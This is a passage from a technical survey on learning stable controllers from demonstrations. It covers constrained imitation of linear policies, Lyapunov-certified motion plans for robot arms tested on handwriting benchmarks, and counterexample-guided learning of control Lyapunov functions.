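1. Fit K to the data, with a penalty for violating the equations under the current P, Q and R.
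2. Hold K fixed and find the P, Q and R that come closest to satisfying the equations.
3. Raise the price on whatever violation is left.

Steps 1 and 2 are convex problems, but the full method is a heuristic and can stop at a suboptimal solution. Palan and colleagues ran it from six starting points and kept the best fit. After finitely many rounds the equations hold only approximately, so the eigenvalues of A + BK are worth computing before the policy is used.

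They tested it on random plants with four states and two inputs, on a linear model of a Boeing 747 in level flight with wind, and on the random plants again with the sign of one in ten input entries flipped. The constrained fit always had a finite long-run cost, while plain fitting sometimes produced unstable policies, whose cost is infinite. The average costs they plot leave out the infinite values, which makes plain fitting look better than it was. But the expert in all three tests was an optimal policy with noise added, so the tests show how useful the constraint is when its assumption holds, not when it fails.

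### Requiring only stability

In *On Imitation Learning of Linear Control Policies*, Havens and Hu (2021) object that the Kalman constraint biases the fit when the expert is not optimal for any quadratic cost, which can be true even of an expert that stabilises the plant. They require only that A + BK be stable.

The set of stabilising gains is not convex, but a standard change of variables deals with this. A gain K is stabilising exactly when some positive definite P makes xᵀPx fall at every step. Writing S = P⁻¹ and L = KS turns this into the condition that the block matrix

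[ S, AS + BL ; (AS + BL)ᵀ, S ]

is positive definite. The matrix is linear in S and L, so this is a *linear matrix inequality*, which convex optimisation can handle. Every stabilising gain corresponds to some S and L, so the change of variables excludes nothing. The difficulty moves to the data term, which is no longer convex because K = LS⁻¹. Havens and Hu solve the problem with ADMM or with projected gradient descent, which takes a step towards a better fit and then moves to the nearest S and L that satisfy the inequality.

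A larger matrix inequality can also make the policy tolerate errors in A and B by bounding the H∞ norm of the closed loop, the largest factor by which the loop can amplify the energy of a disturbance. If this norm, measured between the points where the model error acts, is below γ, the closed loop stays stable for every model error whose amplification is at most 1/γ. The engineer has to choose γ, and too small a value excludes an expert who is not that robust.

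Havens and Hu compared the constraints on random plants with four states, using three kinds of expert:

- **Barely stable experts.** These had gains near the edge of the stable set and were unlikely to be optimal for any quadratic cost. With 5 to 50 pairs, plain fitting often gave unstable policies. The stability-constrained fits followed the expert's trajectories closely throughout, while the Kalman-constrained fit was clearly worse, and the difference persisted as data accumulated.
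- **Optimal experts.** With 2 to 20 pairs, the Kalman constraint was hard to beat, and the ADMM version of the stability constraint approached it only with enough data.
- **Robust experts.** These minimised the H∞ norm. Fits with a bound set 0.1 above the expert's own norm stayed within it in every trial. The Kalman constraint did better than plain stability when pairs were few, because optimal policies have safety margins built in.

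All the constrained fits to optimal experts were stable, even with two pairs. Two pairs give only four equations for the eight entries of K, so the constraint and the penalty on large K must determine the rest. Some of the differences between methods may come from the solvers, since projected gradient descent and ADMM gave different results under the same stability constraint.

The example plant shows why more data can't remove the bias. An expert with K = −0.3 multiplies the state by 0.95 at each step, so a deviation halves in about 14 steps. The Kalman constraint with positive Q keeps the gain at −0.45 or more negative, however many pairs the learner has. A deviation then halves in about three steps, which is too abrupt for an engineer who wanted gentle motion. With few pairs and an unknown expert, the choice depends on whether it is worse to risk a policy that may be too forceful, using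 the Kalman constraint, or one that may be only just stable, using the stability constraint.

### Finding the cost and the gain in one convex program

Palan and colleagues have to alternate because they estimate the gain and the cost together. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, first estimate the expert's gain and closed-loop matrix by least squares, then look for a cost. With K fixed and R chosen in advance, the optimality conditions are linear in P and Q, so a single convex program can solve them. Fixing R loses no generality when there is one input, because only the size of Q relative to R matters. With several inputs, a poor choice of R can rule out the expert's gain.

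They prove that if the estimates are exact, any solution gives a cost for which the expert's policy is optimal, and this policy stabilises the plant. A learner that does not know A and B can get the same solution from noise-free recordings of its own plant, driven by a sufficiently varied input. For three states and one input, the recordings must contain more than ten samples.

With inexact estimates, the program may have no solution. Nguyen and Dao therefore search over P alone for the matrix whose optimal gain is closest to the estimated gain, then compute Q from P. They present this relaxed problem as convex too, but the matrix inequality they print forces Q to be negative semidefinite. The inequality should require Q to be positive semidefinite, and that condition is not convex. On the example plant with R = 1, the correct condition allows P = 0 and every P from 0.5625 upwards, but no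 value in between. The guarantee is therefore secure only for the exact program.

On a three-state model of a power system with exact estimates, the programs that use A and B recovered the expert's gain to within 10⁻¹⁵, and the data-driven one to within 10⁻⁶. An earlier iterative method by Wenqian Xue and colleagues was off by 0.74. When the estimated gain was off by 0.5, the programs that use A and B returned gains off by 0.63, while Nguyen and Dao report an error of only 0.000017 for the data-driven program. That figure is hard to explain, because the program's only information about the expert is the faulty estimate. With an error of 2.5 in the estimate, the exact programs had no solution, and the relaxed ones returned gains off by 3.02 and 1.57.

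Nguyen and Dao also consider a learner whose plant differs from the expert's, for instance because of wear. They assume the difference acts only through the input channel, so the learner's input can cancel it. The gain that cancels it reproduces the expert's motion exactly, but may not be optimal for any standard quadratic cost. For example, an expert on the plant x_{t+1} = 0.95x_t + u_t with gain −0.05 multiplies the state by 0.9 at each step and is optimal for some such cost. On x_{t+1} = 1.25x_t + u_t, the same motion requires a gain of −0.35, which is not optimal for any such cost. The Kalman constraint can therefore introduce bias even when the expert is optimal for its own plant.

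They prove that some stabilising gains are not optimal for any standard cost. Their example is much like the cart on its spring, with a policy that does not depend on the one state the input can change.

Nguyen and Dao's remedy is to add a cross term 2xᵀNᵀu to the cost. With such a term, every stabilising gain is optimal for some cost, as in continuous time. On a perturbed version of the power system, the program with a cross term matched the required gain to within 0.0000016, while the method of Xue and colleagues missed it by 10.8. However, the cost can go negative unless P is small enough relative to R, which Nguyen and Dao's proof overlooks. With the Q and N they report and R = 1, a frequency deviation of one unit together with an input of 2.67 has a cost of about −6.6. The gain may still be optimal among policies that bring the state to rest, but a cost that rewards this combination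 is a poor account of what the expert wanted.

### When the plant is unknown as well

In *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) estimate A, B, Q and R together from a single trajectory of an optimal expert. They work in continuous time, with dx/dt = Ax + Bu and u = −Kx, and assume that the trajectory is varied enough to determine K. The optimality conditions contain products of unknowns. Treating AᵀP as a new unknown Z makes them convex, and the plant matrices are then A = P⁻¹Zᵀ and B = P⁻¹KᵀR. Yu and colleagues prove that the convex problem has the same solutions as the original one, and that after k iterations the error in their solver's objective is at most proportional to 1/k.

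In a test with three states and two inputs, the solver took 19 iterations and 0.3 seconds. Pontryagin Differentiable Programming, a general gradient-based method, took 2,000 iterations and 98.4 seconds and recovered the gain less accurately. Over 100 random plants, the convex method reproduced the trajectory better in 72, with a median squared error less than half as large. All the experts were optimal and noise-free, and Yu and colleagues leave noisy or suboptimal ones to future work.

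They look for a plant and a cost that reproduce the behaviour, which need not be the true ones. This freedom makes the optimality assumption much weaker. For example, the expert with gain 1.5 on dx/dt = x + u is not optimal for any standard quadratic cost. Its state obeys dx/dt = −0.5x, but the same policy also produces this behaviour on the plant dx/dt = 0.25x + 0.5u, where it is optimal for 0.75x² + u². The same construction works for every stable linear closed loop, since one can always choose P large enough relative to R to make Q positive. Assuming optimality then introduces no bias, but it also adds no information about the gain. The resulting certificate applies to the inferred plant, so it doesn't prove that the policy stabilises the real one if the estimate of K is slightly wrong.

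Recordings of an expert with a constant gain K determine only A − BK, not A and B separately. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, use experts with a finite horizon, whose optimal gain changes over time. For example, if the state of a scalar plant decays at rate 0.5 when the gain is 1.5 and at rate 0.2 when it is 1.2, then A and B must both be 1. They prove that any variation in the gain is enough to identify the plant when there is one input, but with several inputs the variation has to involve every input direction.

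The cost is still ambiguous when there are fewer inputs than states, as there were for the cart. Yu and Ni resolve this by assuming that the penalty on the final state is a known multiple of Q, and they give a further condition under which the cost is then unique up to scale. Their estimates converge to the true plant and cost as the measurement noise vanishes and the sampling becomes finer, but the error bounds grow quickly when the gain hardly varies. The deadline makes the plant identifiable, but it also means that optimality no longer guarantees stability. With no penalty on the final state, for example, the optimal gain falls to zero at the deadline whether or not the plant is stable without control, so even knowing the true cost would not prove that the expert's policy converges.

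## Stable motion plans learned from demonstrated movements

A linear policy cannot reproduce a handwritten letter or a reach around an obstacle. Much of the robotics work on such movements leaves the plant out of the learning problem and fits a vector field

dx/dt = f(x)

In this line of work, x is usually the robot's hand position or joint angles, and f(x) is the velocity the robot should have at x, not the drift of the plant. A low-level controller converts the velocities into torques, so the learner needs recorded positions and velocities but no torques or model of the arm. It looks for a velocity field f that matches the recordings and whose trajectories all end at the target, x = 0.

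This amounts to controlling an imaginary plant dx/dt = u, whose input is its velocity. Certificates are much easier to find for this plant than for a real arm, because it has no drift and the input can move the state in any direction. Any smooth function is a CLF if it is zero at the target and, everywhere else, is positive with a non-zero gradient.

Every stable plan also minimises a meaningful cost. If the Lyapunov function V decreases along the plan f, then at each state some positive definite matrix R(x) satisfies R(x)f(x) = −½∇V(x), and by the HJB equation, f is optimal for the cost −½∇V(x)·f(x) + uᵀR(x)u. However, this cost penalises velocity rather than torque and does not account for the arm's weight or motors.

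### Mixtures of linear systems

A vector field, like any policy, still gives a command after someone pushes the robot aside, but fitting the field by ordinary regression does not ensure that the robot then reaches the target. In *Learning Stable Nonlinear Dynamical Systems With Gaussian Mixture Models*, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2011) fitted three demonstrations of a planar movement with several standard methods. With Gaussian mixture regression, trajectories close to the demonstrations stopped just beside the target, at an equilibrium absent from the demonstrations, and others stopped far away or diverged. Gaussian process regression reached the target only from a narrow band around the demonstrations.

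An older method, *dynamic movement primitives*, gets stability from a clock. A linear system pulls each coordinate towards the target, and a learned force gives the movement its shape. A phase variable, which acts as the clock, gradually fades the force out until only the linear pull remains. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard consider this a good choice when timing matters and there is only one demonstration. But if someone holds the arm still for a few seconds, the force keeps fading. The arm then skips part of the shape when released, unless the engineer has added a rule for resetting the clock.

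Their own method, the Stable Estimator of Dynamical Systems (SEDS), has no clock. It blends K linear systems:

f(x) = γ₁(x)A₁x + … + γ_K(x)A_Kx

The weights γ_k(x) are non-negative and add up to 1. They come from a mixture of Gaussians, usually fewer than ten, so each matrix A_k matters most in its own part of the space. Every term is zero at the target, which makes the target an equilibrium. SEDS also requires

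A_k + A_kᵀ ≺ 0 for every k

which means that xᵀ(A_k + A_kᵀ)x is negative for every x other than 0. The rate of change of V = |x|² is the sum of the terms γ_k(x)xᵀ(A_k + A_kᵀ)x, so it is negative away from the target whatever the weights are. Squared distance is therefore a Lyapunov function, and stability is global.

A blend of linear systems can be unstable even when each system is stable by itself. The matrices [−1, 4 ; 0, −1] and [−1, 0 ; 4, −1] both have −1 as their only eigenvalue, so each system converges. An equal blend of the two is [−1, 2 ; 2, −1], which has an eigenvalue of 1, so any nonzero state on the line x₁ = x₂ grows without bound. The SEDS constraint excludes both original matrices.

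The constraint reduces accuracy. *Euclideanizing Flows* (2020) points out that SEDS can represent only movements that always move closer to the target. Suppose a demonstrator starts at (1, 0) with velocity (1, 1) to get around an obstacle, then curves back to the target at the origin. Squared distance initially rises at the rate 2x·f(x) = 2, so no SEDS field can have this velocity at (1, 0). The nearest velocities a SEDS field can have there are close to (0, 1). The learned movement then begins along a circle around the target instead of swinging out, and may hit the obstacle.

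Replacing |x|² with a general quadratic xᵀPx allows elliptical contours, which helps with some shapes. The constraint becomes A_kᵀP + PA_k ≺ 0, which contains products of unknowns and is hard to solve when x has many components. When Agrawal, Kussaba and colleagues tried this on recordings of seven joint angles (*Scalable Learning of High-Dimensional Demonstrations*, 2025), the solver failed to converge. They obtained a solution in 101 seconds by treating each joint as a subsystem with its own small Lyapunov function, then finding weights so that the weighted sum of the seven functions certifies the whole movement.

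### Separating the certificate from the fit

Khansari-Zadeh and Billard (2014), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Function to Ensure Stability*, dealt with the distortion by learning the certificate from the demonstrations too. Their method, CLF-DM, has three steps:

1. Fit an energy function V that falls along as much of the recorded movement as possible.
2. Fit a vector field f̂ to the same recordings with any regression method, ignoring stability.
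3. As the robot moves, add to f̂(x) the smallest velocity u that makes V fall at a required rate ρ(x).

The energy function is a weighted sum of asymmetric quadratic functions:

V(x) = xᵀP₀x + Σ_l β_l(x)[xᵀP_l(x − μ_l)]²

The matrices P₀ and P_l are positive definite, and each μ_l is a point that can be adjusted during fitting. The switch β_l(x) is 1 where xᵀP_l(x − μ_l) is positive and 0 elsewhere, so each term raises V only in part of the space.

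One such term is enough for the demonstrator who swings out from (1, 0). Let P₀ be half the identity matrix, P₁ the identity matrix and μ₁ = (0, 4). Then

V(x) = ½|x|² + (|x|² − 4x₂)²

where the last term counts only if |x|² exceeds 4x₂. That is the region outside a circle of radius 2 centred on (0, 2), which passes through the target. Moving up and to the right from (1, 0) brings the hand closer to the circle. The gradient of V at (1, 0) is (5, −8), so the velocity (1, 1) makes V fall at the rate 3, even though the hand is moving away from the target.

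The correction in the third step has a formula. If ∇V·f̂ is already at or below −ρ, then u is zero. Otherwise

u = −[(∇V·f̂ + ρ)/|∇V|²] ∇V

This is a pointwise min-norm policy of the kind Primbs studied, applied to the imaginary plant dx/dt = f̂(x) + u. With ρ = 0.2, the velocity (1, 1) at (1, 0) needs no correction under the fitted V above, but under V = |x|² it is corrected to (−0.1, 1).

Because the correction provides stability, the engineer can choose the regression method for its accuracy or speed. Khansari-Zadeh and Billard describe the same freedom in *SEDS-II*, where they combined two regression methods to teach a seven-joint arm to put oranges in a bucket, updating the field as new demonstrations came in.

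The energy function still rules out some movements. It increases along every straight line away from the target because each active term has a positive derivative in that direction. A hand that first moves straight back from the target therefore violates the certificate, whatever matrices and points are chosen, and the correction will change its path.

### Handwriting tests and recent learners

The LASA handwriting dataset is the usual test for these methods. It has 30 planar shapes that people drew on a tablet computer. The seven demonstrations of each shape start at different points and end at the same target.

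In *Let the Dynamics Flow*, Pérez-Dattari, Leiva and colleagues (2026) used it to test fields built on *flow matching*. This generative method turns random noise into a sample, here a velocity, by following a second learned vector field for one unit of artificial time. Different noise can give different velocities at the same position, so one model can represent several ways of doing a task.

For stability they use V(x) = |ψ(x) − ψ(0)|², where ψ is a neural network that maps positions to another space. Ordinary distance in that space can correspond to a strongly curved V in the original one, so V need not rise along straight lines. The method has two versions:

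- The *hard* version makes ψ smoothly invertible and projects the generated velocity onto those that make V fall. Global stability follows from the construction.
- The *soft* version penalises violations at sampled states during training. This encourages stability within a bounded region but does not prove it.

Each model was tested on 900 trajectories to count how many missed the target. Plain cloning used the same network as the soft version, but without the stability losses. *Euclideanizing Flows* also maps positions through an invertible network, and PUMA is a neural method that relies on a stability loss.

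| Method | Trajectory error | Trajectories that missed | Source of stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 2.14 | 40.2% | none |
| PUMA | 2.20 | 0% | training loss |
| Flow matching, soft | 2.40 | 0% | training loss |
| Flow matching, hard | 2.64 to 2.66 | 0% | construction |
| *Euclideanizing Flows* | 2.93 | 2.1% | construction |
| CLF-DM | 3.49 | 1.1% | correction |

The error is the root mean squared distance from the demonstrations. Its standard deviation ranges from about 1.4 to 2.7, so the small differences between methods do not mean much. But the constraint clearly matters, since two in five trajectories of the cloned fields failed to reach the target.

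Two methods with a proof missed the target, while two with only a training loss did not. The proofs do not rule out such misses because they assume continuous motion, whereas a computer moves the state in steps. Suppose the target is at the origin and the velocity at (1, 0) is (−0.1, 1), which points slightly inward. A step of 0.1 seconds reduces the distance to the target from 1 to 0.995, but a step of 0.5 seconds increases it to 1.07. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues blame CLF-DM's misses on this effect, and they give their own method an extra condition for finite steps. They attribute the misses of *Euclideanizing Flows* to mappings that change too sharply for accurate simulation.

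Penalties at sampled states become less reliable when there are too many states to sample well. In a simulated chemical reaction with 1,682 state variables, 2.3 per cent of the soft version's trajectories from random starting states missed the target, and none of the hard version's did. But the hard version is slower. In two dimensions, it produced 17 velocities per second on a graphics card, while the soft version produced 342.

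Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*, train three networks together: the field, a Lyapunov function, and a barrier function, which certifies that trajectories avoid known obstacles. They then sample new states, add any that violate the conditions to the training set, and train again until a sample contains no violations. After this training, they use a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to bound how common the remaining violations can be. In their tests, this gives at least 99 per cent confidence that a random state in the workspace has at least a 99 per cent probability of satisfying all the conditions.

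This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because Lyapunov's theorem requires the condition to hold at every state. For planar movements, Binny and colleagues use a square workspace with sides of length 2. A ring of radius 0.5 and width 0.012 around the target covers less than 1 per cent of it. If the field is zero on a circle within that ring, no trajectory that starts outside the circle reaches the target, yet the field could still pass the test. Binny and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is statistical and local, while ABC-DS, a polynomial method they compare with theirs, proves global stability.

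The neural networks were more flexible in return. ABC-DS gave no satisfactory result for two of eight LASA shapes with obstacles, and the networks had the lower mean squared error on four of the other six. On four obstacle layouts from the earlier ABC-DS work, each method had the lower error on two.

Allowing only one target is restrictive, since a robot may be free to pick up a box by either of two handles. *Multi-CONDOR* (Di Marzo, Ramírez Montero and colleagues, 2026) learns one field with several targets. An encoder maps positions to a space where a hand-designed reference field has an attractor for each target. A training loss penalises differences between the encoded movement and the reference.

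They prove that trajectories converge if the two match exactly, the trajectories stay in the workspace, and the encoder keeps the targets and other equilibria distinct. Even then, a trajectory may end at an unstable equilibrium between two targets, although noise would normally push a real robot off it. Training encourages an exact match but does not guarantee it, so the theorem does not certify any particular trained network.

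The tests were still encouraging. Di Marzo and colleagues started trajectories from a 16 by 16 grid of positions and counted as failures those that ended more than about 1 per cent of the workspace's width from every target. Their method had no failures with either two or three targets. StableNODE, an earlier method that corrects its field with an energy function, failed on 0.31 per cent of trajectories with two targets and 7.29 per cent with three, although it reproduced the demonstrations slightly more accurately on average. With the imitation loss alone, the failure rates were 17 and 37 per cent.

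### From the plan to the robot

A Lyapunov function for the target proves that the plan gets there, but not that the robot returns to the demonstrated path after a push. *Contraction* is a stronger property, which means that any two trajectories of the field approach each other exponentially. It holds if the matrix of partial derivatives J(x) = ∂f/∂x satisfies J + Jᵀ ⪯ −2cI at every state for some c > 0, and the distance between two trajectories then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). Staying at the target is itself a trajectory, so all others converge to it. A robot that is pushed aside also approaches the movement it would have made without the push. With Euclidean distance, this condition is even more restrictive than SEDS, because the distance between every pair of trajectories must shrink, not only the distance to the target. A distance measure that varies over the space relaxes the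 restriction.

Asymptotic stability also sets no deadline. Consider the plan

f(x) = −0.1x + (−x₂, x₁)

which has the velocity (−0.1, 1) at (1, 0) and spirals in to the target. The distance shrinks as e^(−0.1t), so a hand that starts a metre away takes 69 seconds to come within a millimetre. Vats, Xia and Figueroa (2026), in *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies*, use time bounds of this kind to check a stable plan for collisions, since the plan itself takes no account of new obstacles.

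A more serious limit is that all these guarantees cover only the plan, not the arm's actual motion. Suppose the arm's actual velocity w follows the planned velocity with a lag τ, so that dw/dt = (f(x) − w)/τ. For the spiral above, the hand still converges if the lag is shorter than 0.1 seconds. With a longer lag it spirals outwards, and at 0.2 seconds its distance from the target eventually grows by about 9 per cent per second. This happens even though the plan is stable and the low-level controller brings the velocity to any constant command.

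For SEDS, Khansari-Zadeh and Billard assume a low-level controller whose output stays bounded when its commands are bounded, and they treat its errors as perturbations from which the field recovers. Treating errors this way is reasonable after a single push, but a lag perturbs the motion continuously. The lag is safe to ignore only if it is short compared with the time the plan takes to change direction and converge.

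The arm's physical limits can also cause failures. Pérez-Dattari and colleagues had a humanoid robot insert a cylinder into a container, using a plan learned from 15 demonstrations. The robot succeeded from most starting poses. The few failures came from the limits of its reach and from near-collisions with its own body, which the plan doesn't account for.

In *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems*, Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) observe that stable motion plans assume a "perfect executor" and propose an architecture that does not need one. It works with any learned field and without access to the robot's low-level controller, which manufacturers often keep closed. The architecture computes a trajectory from the field in advance and keeps the robot close to it by adding two corrections to the planned velocity.

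The first is the smallest velocity that makes a CLF of the tracking error fall exponentially. This resembles the correction in CLF-DM, except that the CLF measures distance from a moving point on the trajectory. To choose that point, the algorithm compares the robot's recent path with the next stretch of the plan, allowing for differences in speed. A robot that someone has held back can then resume where it left off without taking a shortcut to catch up.

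An adaptive controller provides the other correction. It predicts the next state from the commanded velocity, compares the prediction with the measured state, and uses the difference to estimate how far the robot's actual velocity deviates from the command. It then filters out rapid changes in the estimate and subtracts the result from the next command.

Pathak and colleagues tested the architecture in simulation on LASA shapes, measuring how far the robot's path strayed from the plan. With disturbances and an imperfect low-level controller, the CLF correction alone reduced the deviation to 63–71 per cent of its uncorrected value. Adding the adaptive controller reduced it to 20–24 per cent. They have not yet tested the architecture on a robot arm.

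They also prove that the robot stays within a fixed distance of the planned trajectory, and that this bound eventually tightens, more so with faster sampling and a filter that passes quicker changes. The proof assumes that the discrepancy in velocity is bounded and depends smoothly on the robot's position alone. The lagging arm violates this assumption because its discrepancy also depends on its current speed. When the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees that the robot reaches a small region around the target, but not that it converges to the target itself.

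## Querying a demonstrator and verifying each candidate function

A certificate for a real arm has to account for gravity, momentum and the limits of the motors. Finding one from a fixed set of recordings is risky, because a function that falls at every recorded state may fail at a state nobody recorded. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, let the algorithm choose the states instead. Their method has three parts:

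- The *demonstrator* returns an input for any state. It can be any program, or in principle a person.
- The *learner* computes a polynomial V that is consistent with all the inputs returned so far.
- The *verifier* either proves that V is a CLF or finds a state where it fails. This *counterexample* becomes the next query to the demonstrator.

The learner and the verifier both use the plant's equations, so the method needs a model.

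### A cart with a rotating arm

Their running example is a machine called TORA, short for translational oscillations with a rotational actuator. A spring ties a frictionless cart to a wall, and the only motor turns a weighted arm inside the cart. The controller has to bring everything to rest by swinging the arm. After a change of coordinates, the dynamics are

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = −x₁ + ε sin x₃

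dx₃/dt = x₄

dx₄/dt = u

Here x₁ and x₂ describe the oscillation of the cart, x₃ and x₄ are the angle and angular velocity of the arm, and ε measures how strongly the arm pulls on the cart. The input u must lie between −1.5 and 1.5. The state must stay in the box where |x₃| ≤ 2 and |x₁|, |x₂| and |x₄| are each at most 1.

The demonstrator is a *model predictive controller* (MPC). At each step it simulates the next 30 steps, searches for inputs that keep the total of |x|² + u² low, applies the first of them and then plans again. It brought TORA to rest in hundreds of simulations, but there is no proof that it always does, and it must solve an optimisation problem at every step. The aim is to replace it with a policy that is provably stable and needs little computation.

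### One iteration

The learner looks for V among combinations c₁g₁(x) + … + c_r g_r(x) of fixed functions, usually monomials. A quadratic V in four variables has ten coefficients, one for each product x_i x_j, so the learner searches a ten-dimensional space.

With ε = 0.1, the candidate V = |x|² fails at the state (0, 1, 1, 0). The arm is not turning there, so the input has no immediate effect on V, which rises at the rate 2ε sin 1, or about 0.17.

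The algorithm now queries the demonstrator at this state. If the answer is u = −1, the state moves with velocity (1, 0.084, 0, −1). The rate of change of V is linear in the coefficients, so requiring V to fall gives a linear inequality:

c₁₂ + c₁₃ + 0.17c₂₂ + 0.08c₂₃ − c₂₄ − c₃₄ < 0

where c_ij multiplies x_i x_j. Requiring V to be positive at the same state gives another, c₂₂ + c₂₃ + c₃₃ > 0. Each inequality keeps one side of a plane in coefficient space and discards the other. The candidate |x|² has c₂₂ = 1 and no cross terms, so it violates the inequality for the decrease, and the algorithm discards it along with every other function on the wrong side.

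Without the demonstrator, the learner could require only that *some* input between −1.5 and 1.5 make V fall at each counterexample. Because the rate of change is linear in u, V must then fall for u = 1.5 or for u = −1.5. The learner would have to consider both cases each time, which could produce about a million combinations after 20 counterexamples. A demonstrated input replaces the two cases with a single condition at each state, so the set of remaining coefficients is always a convex polytope, which is easy to search.

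However, the algorithm can discard valid CLFs. A function that decreases at (0, 1, 1, 0) only when u is positive may be a valid CLF, but the demonstrator's answer u = −1 rules it out. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan call V *compatible with the demonstrator* if it decreases at every state under the demonstrator's input. Such a V is a Lyapunov function for the demonstrator's closed loop.

### Why the search ends

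The learner's next candidate is the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the polytope, which it can compute by convex optimisation. Any point left in the polytope could be the candidate, but if the learner chose one near a corner, the next inequality might remove only a small part of the polytope.

If this candidate fails, the new inequalities exclude the centre. By a theorem of Tarasov, Khachiyan and Erlikh, the largest ellipsoid in the remaining polytope then has at most 8/9 of the previous volume, whatever the direction of the cut. The coefficients start in a box from −Δ to Δ, whose largest ellipsoid is a ball of radius Δ. The search stops when the ellipsoid has less volume than a ball of radius δ. The starting volume is (Δ/δ)^r times the final one, so the number of iterations is at most about

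r ln(Δ/δ) / ln(9/8)

In the experiments, Δ was 100 and δ was 0.001. For ten coefficients the bound is about 980 iterations, but TORA needed only 76. The bound grows in proportion to r. The 2017 proof used the volume of the whole polytope, which gave a bound that grows with r².

In the 2018 version, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan state a theorem that the loop either finds a CLF or proves that no combination of the chosen functions is *robustly* compatible with the demonstrator. A combination is robustly compatible if it stays compatible when its coefficients change by up to δ. The theorem assumes that the coefficients lie in the starting box and that the verifier makes no mistakes.

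They also show that if the demonstrator's policy is smooth and brings the state to the target exponentially fast from everywhere in a bounded region, some polynomial V is compatible with that policy in the region. But the proof does not give the polynomial's degree, so a failed search may only mean that the learner needs more monomials.

A bad demonstrator can also make the search fail. On the plant dx/dt = x + u, the policy u = −0.5x is too weak to stabilise the state. Under this policy, V = cx² changes at the rate cx², so c would have to be positive for V to be positive and negative for V to decrease. The learner therefore finds no candidate, even though x² is a CLF. But a bad demonstrator cannot make the algorithm return a wrong certificate, because the verifier checks V against the plant without using the demonstrator.

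### What the verifier proves

The verifier looks for a non-zero state where V is not positive, and for one where no allowed input makes V fall. For TORA, the latter is a state where

∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 1.5 |∂V/∂x₄|

so that the drift raises V at least as fast as the motor can lower it. If f and V are polynomials, the verifier has to decide whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a non-zero solution. This is NP-hard in general, so Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan solve an easier problem, a *semidefinite program*, which is a convex optimisation problem over matrices.

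1. List the monomials up to some degree in a vector m, starting with 1, and form the matrix Z = mmᵀ. Every polynomial in the inequalities is then a linear function of the entries of Z.
2. Drop the requirement that Z comes from an actual state. Require only that Z is positive semidefinite and that its top-left entry is 1.
3. Look for any such Z that satisfies the inequalities, other than the one for x = 0.

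With one state variable and m = (1, x), for instance, the entries of Z are 1, x and x². The relaxed problem also admits a matrix with 1 in the place of x and 4 in the place of x², which no state can produce. But it still includes every real state, so if it has no solution except x = 0, V is a CLF. (The 2018 paper prints a stronger condition on Z, which would exclude the real states too. The proof works with the condition given here.)

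When the solver finds another matrix, V may be invalid, or it may be a valid CLF that the relaxation cannot certify. The algorithm treats both cases alike. It takes a state from the entries of Z that stand for x₁ to x₄, queries the demonstrator at that state, and imposes the new inequalities on Z itself. These inequalities are still linear in the coefficients and still exclude the candidate, so the bound on iterations still holds.

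Rejecting a valid function therefore costs at least an iteration, and the search can fail altogether if the relaxation rejects every valid candidate. Apart from numerical error in the solver, it cannot approve an invalid one. Longer lists of monomials make the relaxation more accurate. With monomials up to degree 3, the search on TORA failed after 118 iterations, and with degree 4 it succeeded, returning

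V = 1.60x₁² + 0.07x₁x₂ − 0.66x₁x₃ − 1.85x₁x₄ + 1.22x₂² + 0.31x₂x₃ − 0.28x₂x₄ + 0.44x₃² + 0.80x₃x₄ + 1.69x₄²

The large negative coefficient of x₁x₄ makes V smaller when x₁ and x₄ have the same sign, so V is lower when the arm swings in step with the cart. A version of Sontag's formula for limited inputs turns V into a policy.

The guarantee covers only trajectories that start in the part of the box where V is below about 1, because larger level sets reach outside the box. With the other variables at zero, for example, x₁ can start at most 0.79 from zero. The verifier also used a cubic approximation of sin x₃, so the proof strictly applies only to the approximate plant.

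### Results on eight problems

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan tested the method on eight control problems, using a quadratic V and an MPC demonstrator for each. Besides TORA, they used an inverted pendulum on a cart, a bicycle-like robot, two such robots together, a ducted-fan aircraft in forward flight and in hover, and a unicycle following a path in two segments. Most of the tasks were to reach a target region without leaving a safe set, which requires V to meet slightly different conditions.

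They also ran two alternatives. The first follows Khansari-Zadeh's approach to learning certificates from data. It queries the demonstrator at random states and has the verifier check the resulting V, but doesn't use counterexamples. The second is a *bilinear* method with no demonstrator, which alternates between improving V with the policy fixed and improving the policy with V fixed.

| System | States | Inputs | Queries | Iterations | Minutes | Random queries: runs that succeeded | Bilinear method |
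|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 4 | 1 | 19 | 76 | 8 | 60% | solved |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 1 | 34 | 50 | 19 | 30% | solved |
| Bicycle | 4 | 2 | 7 | 25 | 1 | 100% | solved |
| Two bicycles | 8 | 4 | 30 | 81 | 46 | 0% | numerical failure |
| Forward flight | 4 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 10 | 0% | numerical failure |
| Hover | 6 | 2 | 57 | 124 | 47 | 0% | failed |
| Unicycle, segment 1 | 3 and time | 2 | 23 | 71 | 12 | 45% | no starting point |
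| Unicycle, segment 2 | 3 and time | 2 | 2 | 57 | 4 | 60% | no starting point |

There are fewer queries than iterations because ruling out a candidate that is not positive requires no demonstration. The table shows results for the best settings. With the least accurate relaxation tested, the search failed on every system. Even so, the results in the table were a large improvement on 2017, when the two bicycles took 536 iterations and about five hours.

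Choosing the states well greatly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. On TORA, it took 19 demonstrated inputs to succeed, compared with at least 535 for random queries. The demonstrations mattered too. An earlier method by the same researchers, which used only counterexamples, found no CLF for any of the eight problems within two hours. The bilinear method needs a linear policy to start from, and the unicycle's linearised dynamics do not provide one.

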